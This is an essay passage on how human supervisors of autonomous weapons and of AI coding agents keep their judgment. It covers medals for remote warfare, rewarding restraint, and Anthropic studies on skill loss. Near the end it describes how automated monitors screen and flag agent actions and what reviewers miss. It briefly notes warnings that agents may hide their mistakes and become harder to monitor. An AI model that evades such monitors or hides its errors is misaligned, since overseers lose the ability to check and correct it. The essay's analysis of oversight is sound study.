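The assumption that newcomers do worse could be wrong. The Polish doctors who trained with AI did better without it than their colleagues, but they had also carried out whole examinations themselves. Before directing any CCAs, managers could get similar practice in a simulator by identifying contacts and deciding whether to fire, without the software's recommendations. A tour in the back seat of a crewed fighter would be better still, but more expensive.

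An air force could also record veteran pilots' debriefings and keep the cases in which they hesitated or held fire, including those that turned out to be mistakes, along with the pilots' reasons. Trainee managers could judge each case before hearing what the pilot had done. This would be a working version of the library of exemplars that Steen and colleagues imagine. The Air Force would have to start collecting cases during the first teaming trials, while most of the people directing CCAs still know how to do the job without them.

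## Honour and status for remote warfare, and the 2013 medal dispute

A library of veteran pilots' decisions would give newcomers people to imitate. Armed forces already provide such examples more publicly through medals, promotions and badges. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Drones, courage, and military culture* that people develop virtue partly because their community values it and acknowledges those who have it, which is why exemplars matter so much in accounts of virtue. A recruit who hears a medal citation learns what kind of act her service admires.

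A medal cannot make its recipient virtuous, because a soldier who holds fire to win one has not chosen the act for its own sake, as Aristotle says virtue requires. The people who learn from medals are mostly those watching, and they probably learn more from promotions and a commander's everyday praise, because few soldiers come close to a high decoration. Still, if a service honours only strikes, a lieutenant who stops one has no example to follow.

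### Two months in 2013

On 13 February 2013 Leon Panetta, the outgoing US Defense Secretary, announced the Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone crews, cyber specialists and others who affected combat from a distance. He said existing medals did not recognise this kind of contribution, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Press Briefing by Secretary Panetta from the Pentagon* (2013). The new medal would honour achievements "that do not involve acts of valor or physical risk".

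According to Air Force News Service's *AF releases criteria for new combat medal* (2013), the medal was for a single act anywhere in the world. The act had to involve hands-on use of a weapon, including a remotely controlled one, or any other activity with a direct and immediate effect on an operation "against a target". A commander had to verify the effect, and the head of the service had to approve the award. Enlisted airmen who received it would gain five points towards promotion.

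The dispute was over the medal's rank, just below the Distinguished Flying Cross and above both the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. Soldiers can earn the Bronze Star for heroism or for good service in war, and the Purple Heart goes to those the enemy has wounded or killed. KPBS (2013) reported that critics called the new award the "Nintendo medal". Members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to lower the medal's rank, and Representative Joe Wilson sent the Pentagon a letter that 48 other members had signed.

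Chuck Hagel, who became Defense Secretary on 27 February, at first refused to change anything. According to *Hagel Will Not Reduce Drone Medal's Precedence* (2013), he told the Veterans of Foreign Wars that he accepted the military chiefs' judgment, and a spokesman said the Joint Chiefs had recommended the medal unanimously. Within days he ordered a review under their chairman, General Martin Dempsey. Lyle (2013) reported in *SecDef directs review of Distinguished Warfare Medal* that the Pentagon had stopped producing the medal and that nobody had yet been nominated for it. On 15 April Hagel cancelled it, again following the Joint Chiefs' advice, and ordered a small device that recipients could wear on existing medals instead.

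### Honour for risk and honour for effect

Opponents of the medal's rank held that the highest honours belong to people who risk their lives. Manchin (2013) argued this in the Senate in *Military Medal Precedence*. He supported the medal itself, but he and 21 other senators objected to ranking an award "earned in relative safety" above awards for people who had faced the enemy. Nineteen veterans' and service organisations made a similar argument to President Obama in a letter that VFW (2013) published. They accepted that drone operators had a "tremendous and immediate impact", but said the ranking had badly damaged morale.

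Manchin's best evidence was the history of the Bronze Star. In the Second World War, American airmen could earn the Air Medal, and General George Marshall told President Roosevelt that it had hurt the morale of the infantry, who had heavier losses and more miserable lives. The army responded by creating the Bronze Star for ground troops. Such honours partly acknowledge what soldiers have endured. The Purple Heart does so most clearly, since a soldier can earn it by being hit while asleep. It recognises a sacrifice, and soldiers can learn little from it about how to behave.

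The Pentagon based its case for the medal on effect and skill. Juliet Beyler, a Pentagon personnel official, pointed out that only 2.4 percent of Bronze Stars carried the "V" for valour (Garamone 2013, *New Medal Recognizes Changing Face of Conflict, Official Says*). Most therefore went to people who had done their jobs well in a war zone, and it is hard to see why an exceptional act performed remotely from Nevada must always rank lower. But the veterans' groups had compared the new medal specifically with the Bronze Star with "V". Medals are ranked without regard to the letters attached to them, so the Pentagon could not place its medal above the ordinary Bronze Star without also placing it above the one for valour.

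Hagel had also argued that several medals not given for valour already outranked the Bronze Star. Manchin replied that those medals, such as the Legion of Merit, reward long service, while the new one rewarded a single act. The distinction is fair, but by drawing it Manchin conceded that physical danger was never the only basis for ranking a medal highly.

An action's effect is also a poor measure of character. An operator who fires accurately at a target someone else has chosen may change a battle without exercising much moral judgment, and the importance of the target is partly luck. Sparrow takes the hostility to the medal as a sign that much of the public, and part of the military, did not think drone operators were really "at war". The documents only partly support this reading, because Manchin and the veterans' groups praised the operators' work and objected mainly to the medal's rank.

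Neither side proposed to honour restraint, which does not appear in Panetta's announcement, the Air Force criteria, Manchin's speech or the veterans' letter. Panetta singled out contributions that "remove the enemy from the field of battle". The Pentagon's examples of eligible people were a drone operator who drops a bomb or takes out a target, a cyber specialist who carries out or fends off an attack, and someone who directs troops from afar.

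The wording might still have covered a refusal to fire. The Reaper crew that declined to attack friendly troops in 2015 had a direct and immediate effect on an engagement, and a generous commander could have nominated them. But he would have had to argue that not attacking was an achievement. The crew could not have won a medal for valour either, because the Air Force defined valour as heroism with exposure to the enemy and personal risk, which excludes moral courage at a console.

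### An earlier proposal to reward restraint

In 2010, three years before the medal dispute, the British general Nick Carter, who commanded NATO troops in southern Afghanistan, proposed recognising soldiers for "courageous restraint" as civilian deaths in the country were rising. NATO commanders planned to use existing awards rather than create a new medal, according to USNI Blog's *A Medal For Courageous Restraint?* The proposal still set off a rumour that American soldiers were receiving medals for not firing, which Snopes (2010) rated false. Commanders had considered the idea briefly and shelved it.

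The blog's author, a civilian, thought the plan had no chance because other soldiers would see such an award as a warning that its owner had endangered comrades when shooting would have worked. This objection is serious on patrol, where holding fire can get someone killed, but much weaker at the lieutenant's console, unless the truck is carrying rockets towards friendly troops.

NATO's proposal would not have helped her either, because it was meant to honour restraint by troops who took "personal risk" to calm a dangerous situation, which still tied the honour to bodily danger.

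### The R device

The device that Hagel ordered took almost three years to arrive. In January 2016 the Pentagon finished a wider review of its awards and created three categories, described in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Decorations and Awards Review Results*. A "V" would now mark only valour, a new "C" good service under combat conditions, and a new "R" a remote but direct impact on combat. The Pentagon also limited the Bronze Star for good service to people who had faced hostile action or a significant risk of it. This met much of the veterans' complaint, because the combat medals now went more strictly to people who had been in danger.

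The R device is harder to earn for restraint than the cancelled medal would have been. The 2013 criteria included "any other activity" with an immediate effect on an operation, but the R requires direct, hands-on use of a weapon system, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF releases criteria for new valor "V", combat "C" and remote "R" devices*. Unlike the R, the C device can recognise good work over a long period.

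These rules suit a Reaper pilot much better than a supervisor of autonomous weapons. The lieutenant might count as using a weapon when she approves a strike, but probably not when she vetoes one. An officer on the loop who watches a weapon all night and correctly leaves it alone has not touched it. As the machine does more, the supervisor does less that the R can recognise.

Remote crews have since gained some of the status they lacked in 2013. The Air Force awarded its first R devices in 2018 and included the protection of ground forces in its criteria, so a refusal that saved friendly troops might qualify. In February 2023, five Reaper airmen received the Defense Superior Service Medal with an R device for a "complex kinetic engagement", military language for an attack. Munguia (2023), in *Hunters awarded Defense Superior Service Medals*, ranks this award with the Distinguished Flying Cross,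 slightly above the level planned for Panetta's medal. Munguia also calls it the first time a remote crew had received recognition equivalent to a manned crew's for a similar act.

### New careers for operators

By 2026 the American services were creating careers around uncrewed systems as well as medals:

- The Navy lets operators of uncrewed vessels earn the Craftmaster insignia, a rare badge with a ship's wheel and crossed anchors, according to Seck (2026), in *Navy unmanned vessel operators are now earning specialized badges*.
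- The Army trains about 30 soldiers a week in a new drone specialty called 15X, according to Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*. That would be about 1,500 a year.
- In October the Army announced the job of robotics technician, an expert who will advise commanders on how to use autonomous systems, as Fletcher (2026) reported in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*.

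Careers may matter more than medals for moral skill, because people have to stay in a job to become good at it. Hawley found that Patriot soldiers often left before they were really proficient. A robotics technician with ten years' experience could be the senior officer who reviews the lieutenant's decisions and explains what she missed. *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* recommends new career paths for operators because recognition and prospects help sustain a soldier's commitment to daily duty. The paper is exploratory and does not measure morale. It is too early to tell whether the new jobs will keep experienced people in service.

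The Army is also sending a different message about status. *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* (Sampson, 2026) reports the Army's August announcement that an infantry battalion would return to its airborne mission after less than a year as an experimental drone unit. The Army's acting chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, stressed "warrior ethos" and the fundamentals of soldiering. The battalion's task was to learn lessons and pass them on, so ending the experiment need not be a demotion for drone operators.

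The Army's first Best Drone Warfighter Competition, held in February 2026, shows more clearly what it praises in operators. More than 200 people took part, and the event tested speed, precision, teamwork and creativity, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Winners of the Inaugural Best Drone Warfighter Competition* (2026). Competitors raced drones, hunted targets in pairs and presented their own inventions. These are useful skills, and the event did not have to cover everything. But the Army's account does not mention any targets that a good operator should leave alone, which would have been easy to include in the hunt.

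### Ukraine's points for hits

Ukraine's drone operators complicate the American argument because many of them work within range of enemy weapons, so nobody could call their honours "earned in relative safety". *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* notes that they often work in isolation, with a heavy workload and gruesome video. Sparrow points out that a drone pilot's safety depends on the enemy as well as the aircraft. An enemy with cruise missiles could attack the bases in the United States, though he adds that the janitors there would then need courage too.

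By 2025 Ukraine had also tied material rewards to results. Drone units submit video of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits, and exchange the points for drones and other equipment. This makes military sense because it sends scarce equipment to the units that use it best and gives commanders reliable data on what they have hit. But it rewards only strikes that appear on video, so a pilot who spares a truck because she thinks it is probably civilian earns nothing, and her unit may have fewer drones next month. Her comrades share that loss, which adds to any consequences she already faces for missing a target.

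The scheme reportedly gives more points for a captured soldier than for a dead one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for its own. If so, the pilots who guided Ruslan Anitin to their lines would have earned more by sparing him than by killing him. This shows that an armed force can reward restraint when there is something to count, such as a prisoner who can be photographed and exchanged. A pilot's correct decision not to attack a farmer driving home leaves no such record.

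### Recognising a strike that never happened

Suppose the lieutenant's commander wants to honour good vetoes and starts by counting them. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the lieutenant's eight good vetoes outweighed about 50 mistaken ones. But if investigators learn the truth about one case in ten, her record would look terrible, with an average of about five proven missed targets and less than one proven good veto.

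Rewarding every veto would be worse, because an operator could earn the reward by vetoing at random. Rewarding only vetoes that were proven right would favour lucky operators. If the child on the motorbike had turned out to be a parcel, nobody would have considered giving a medal to the acting sergeant who spoke up.

Armed forces could instead honour good judgment over a whole posting. A board could read a sample of a supervisor's approvals and vetoes, with the reasons she gave at the time, and recommend her for an ordinary service medal if her judgment was consistently good. This would not require a new decoration, though it would help if the R device could also recognise sustained work. The board would have to review approvals as well as vetoes, since approving a difficult strike for good reasons can take as much judgment as stopping one.

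Commanders can immediately take the simpler step of praising a reasonable veto in front of the unit, even one that let a real target escape. This would embarrass them somewhat, because it admits that their own target list may contain mistakes. A decoration for Petrov would likewise have drawn attention to the faults in the Soviet warning system. Soldiers whom the escaped target later attacked would also find the praise hard to accept, so a commander would have to explain why the decision was reasonable when the supervisor made it.

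Recognition should also go to people who don't operate the weapons. The American analyst who noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 did the kind of work that can keep a school off a target list. If someone had acted on the observation, there would have been no strike to veto, and probably no one would have considered the analyst for a medal.

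## What military supervision suggests about people who oversee advanced AI

Civilians now supervise machines too. A software engineer who used to write programs may now describe what she wants, let an AI system write the code, and decide whether to accept it. Her position is much like the lieutenant's. Her employer gives her the final say because she knows how to do the work, but the better the system gets, the less of the work she does herself. Her knowledge may fade, or her successor may never acquire it, but whoever reviews the code will still have the final say.

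Vallor's premise that only people with experience of similar decisions are fit to overrule a machine would also apply to engineers who oversee advanced AI. But the military case can't be used to predict how that work will affect them, because nobody seems to have measured soldiers' moral skill before and after automation. Programmers are easier to test, so for now armed forces may learn more from the comparison than AI companies do.

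### The paradox of supervision

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work and it made them 50 percent more productive. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, so they spent much of their time with Claude checking and correcting its output.

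Using Claude well requires supervising it, but supervising it requires coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One employee worried less about losing the skills than about no longer being able to use AI safely on important tasks.

The interviews suggest how the loss happens. An engineer who hunts for a difficult bug herself reads a lot of irrelevant code, and so learns how the whole system works. If Claude takes her straight to the bug, she learns much less. This matters when the AI's proposal is plausible but wrong. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

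A senior engineer said he could check Claude's work because he had learned to program without it. If he were starting now, he said, he would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning. Another regretted that junior colleagues came to him with fewer questions, though he thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster.

Some staff were not worried. One expected to recover the lost skills if he ever needed them. Another said that people who fear "getting rusty" assume programmers will one day go back to working without AI, which he doubted. That is a good reply if the skill is useful only for writing code, but a reviewer may need it even if nobody writes code by hand again.

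These are self-reports from employees who were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. Anthropic sells Claude, so it had little reason to exaggerate the loss of skill. The study shows that some engineers fear losing skills, but it did not test whether they had lost any.

### A trial with 52 programmers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write complete, correct answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on understanding the concepts, reading code and finding errors in it, which are skills a reviewer needs.

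The programmers who had AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think the first group learned to recognise errors by solving them. If so, beginners, like the lieutenant, learn less when they work with a better machine.

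How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65 percent on the quiz. Four had it write everything and averaged 39 percent. Four others repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, and they were the slowest group and scored lowest, with 24 percent. These groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions.

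The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses the trial to illustrate how novices can fail to become skilled, which Natali and colleagues, writing about medicine, call upskilling inhibition. It describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and were new only to this library. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so general experience did not make up for the missing practice.

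The trial lasted about an hour, and nobody tested the programmers again. They had no job that required them to learn the library. The trial's result contrasts with that of the Polish colonoscopy trainees, who did better after training with AI. This may be because the trainees' AI only marked suspicious spots, while the programmers' assistant could do the whole task. The lieutenant's software sends her a finished recommendation, so in this respect she is closer to the programmers.

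### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Since 2025, AI systems have taken over much more of the work of AI research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

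The figure is an estimate from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Outsiders have trouble checking this kind of claim. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had unusually good access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

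Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it measures what the machine does, not how good its supervisors are. Anthropic reported that the average number of human interventions in its own staff's coding sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have learned when to leave Claude alone, or they may have stopped looking closely. A fall in the lieutenant's vetoes would be ambiguous in the same way.

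Anthropic also uses software to watch its AI agents for misbehaviour. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time. One system screens every action before it happens. Another reviews records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, or one or two in every thousand. Further automated checks reduce these to about 50 for people to review, or roughly one in every one to two million records.

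From those 50 cases, the reviewers learn what serious misbehaviour looks like when the software catches it, but not what the software misses. Reading records at random would hardly help. If one record in 100,000 contained something serious that the software had overlooked, someone who read 50 random records a week would expect to find one about every 38 years. Invented cases, like those in the proposed military reliance drills, would show the reviewers much sooner what the software overlooks.

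### Differences between code and strikes

An engineer can usually run a program before anyone depends on it, and if a fault appears later, she can often restore the previous version. A lieutenant who approves a strike on a truck cannot test the strike first or undo it afterwards. The engineer's mistakes are therefore less harmful, and she gets better feedback. She might learn within minutes whether the code she approved works, while the lieutenant may never learn who was in the truck.

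But tests find only the problems someone thought to test for. The solution that worried the security engineer might have passed every test. Anthropic's staff preferred to delegate work they could check easily, and many kept design decisions for themselves. If companies automate the easily checked work first, people will increasingly be left to judge work with poor feedback, like the lieutenant's. Staff are already delegating more design work, with design and planning rising from 1 percent to 10 percent of internal Claude Code sessions between February and August 2025, though staff may also have changed how they used the tool.

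People who review an AI system's work can also check it with other software, and they usually have time to do so. Armed forces could build similar checks, but the second program would need independent information about a possible target, and often there is only one video feed. Software checks on AI may not be independent either, because two models trained in similar ways may overlook the same fault, just as two identical Collaborative Combat Aircraft may misidentify the same contact.

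An enemy tries to deceive the lieutenant's software and changes tactics when the software works well. Most code is not written to fool its reviewer, so an engineer's sense of where an AI system fails should stay useful for longer than the lieutenant's, at least until a new model replaces the system. The difference would shrink if AI systems hid their own mistakes. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* mentions researchers' warnings that more autonomous agents may behave in ways their makers did not intend and become harder to monitor.

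The lieutenant also works under orders and military law, and soldiers may die if she wrongly refuses a strike. An engineer who rejects a change usually risks only a delay and some annoyance. She still feels some of the same pressure, because the work of her colleagues and of many agents may be waiting for her. Human review has become the slowest step at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

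Finally, the programmers' quiz measured technical skill. Its results support the claim that people who receive finished answers learn less about spotting errors, which the lieutenant also has to do, but they are not evidence that people become worse at deciding whether to spare someone.

### When the system is better than its overseer

Vallor recommends that people keep practising to counter the loss of skill, but practice helps only if the supervisor could once do the work well enough to judge it. One Anthropic engineer, who normally worked on the parts of software that users never see, built a complex interface with Claude. He said it "did a way better job than I ever would've". He had never had the skill to judge the interface in detail.

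The strictest version of Vallor's premise would disqualify him, because Claude is better at building interfaces than he is, and would eventually disqualify everyone who supervises a system better than any human at its task. But people could still judge the interface, since the company's designers saw it and were impressed. People can often recognise good work they could not have produced, especially if they can consult a specialist or try the result out.

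This becomes harder as tasks grow longer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, testers found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what they could measure. An engineer with half an hour to review two days' work cannot retrace all of it, so she needs a sense of where such work tends to go wrong to choose which parts to check. Past practice gives her this for mistakes that humans also make, but to anticipate those that only the machine makes, she has to study the machine, as Wood wants handlers to do.

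The lieutenant is in a similar position when the software identifies vehicles better than she can. Practice at identifying trucks will not make her as good as the software, though it may help her notice when the software is badly wrong. She has a stronger reason to practise the decisions that remain hers when the identification is correct, such as whether destroying the truck is worth the lives of bystanders. An AI researcher's equivalent decisions are which question is worth asking and whether the answer settles it. If the researcher hands those decisions to the AI as well, checking individual results will not show her that the research is heading in the wrong direction.

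### What each field could borrow

Some of Anthropic's engineers solve problems without Claude to maintain their skills. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2025) compares such engineers to a police officer with a desk job who still needs to practice at the shooting range. But a police force can require that practice. Leaving it to individuals means relying on their willpower, which Ferdman advises against.

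Companies could schedule regular work without AI and not lose much output. Suppose AI makes an engineer 50 percent more productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, and she works without it one day in ten. In ten days she produces 14.5 days' worth of unaided work instead of 15, a loss of about 3 percent. If AI made her ten times as productive, the loss would be 9 percent, and it could never exceed 10 percent. Competition is probably the main obstacle, since a company that gives up even 3 percent may worry about rivals that do not. Armed forces face the same worry in war, but less so in peacetime, when they could give supervisors much more practice.

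Rotation would serve the same purpose over longer periods. Reviewers could spend a few weeks each year building something themselves, and the lieutenant could serve in a unit where people still select targets. Software companies can do this more easily because their staff can practise on real work without endangering anyone. But reviewers who rotate too often will not know the weak points of the projects they join.

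Armed forces already certify weapon crews, and AI companies could require similar certification before someone approves important work alone. The test should consist largely of plausible mistakes, to avoid repeating the Patriot crews' rote drills. If reviewers had to find 15 of 20 planted errors, someone who usually catches four in five would pass about 80 percent of the time, and someone who catches half would pass about 2 percent of the time. Reviewers would need a second attempt, since about one good reviewer in five would fail the first. The test should also include some correct work, and reviewers should retake it when the system changes substantially.

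Nobody seems to have tested whether rotation or certification keeps overseers of AI competent. Companies could test this more cheaply than armed forces could, because they can plant errors in code that no one will use and count how many each reviewer finds.

The lieutenant could in turn be trained to work like the programmers who asked the assistant about concepts and solved the tasks themselves. She could ask her software what it detects on the truck and which other vehicles in the district look similar, and then decide for herself what the truck is.

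Armed forces could also publish figures like Anthropic's, such as how many recommendations their software makes and how many a person examines. Secrecy would limit what they could tell the public, but legislators could see the figures in confidence. Both companies and armed forces should also measure how well the people in charge can still do the work when the machine is switched off, which Anthropic's percentages do not show.
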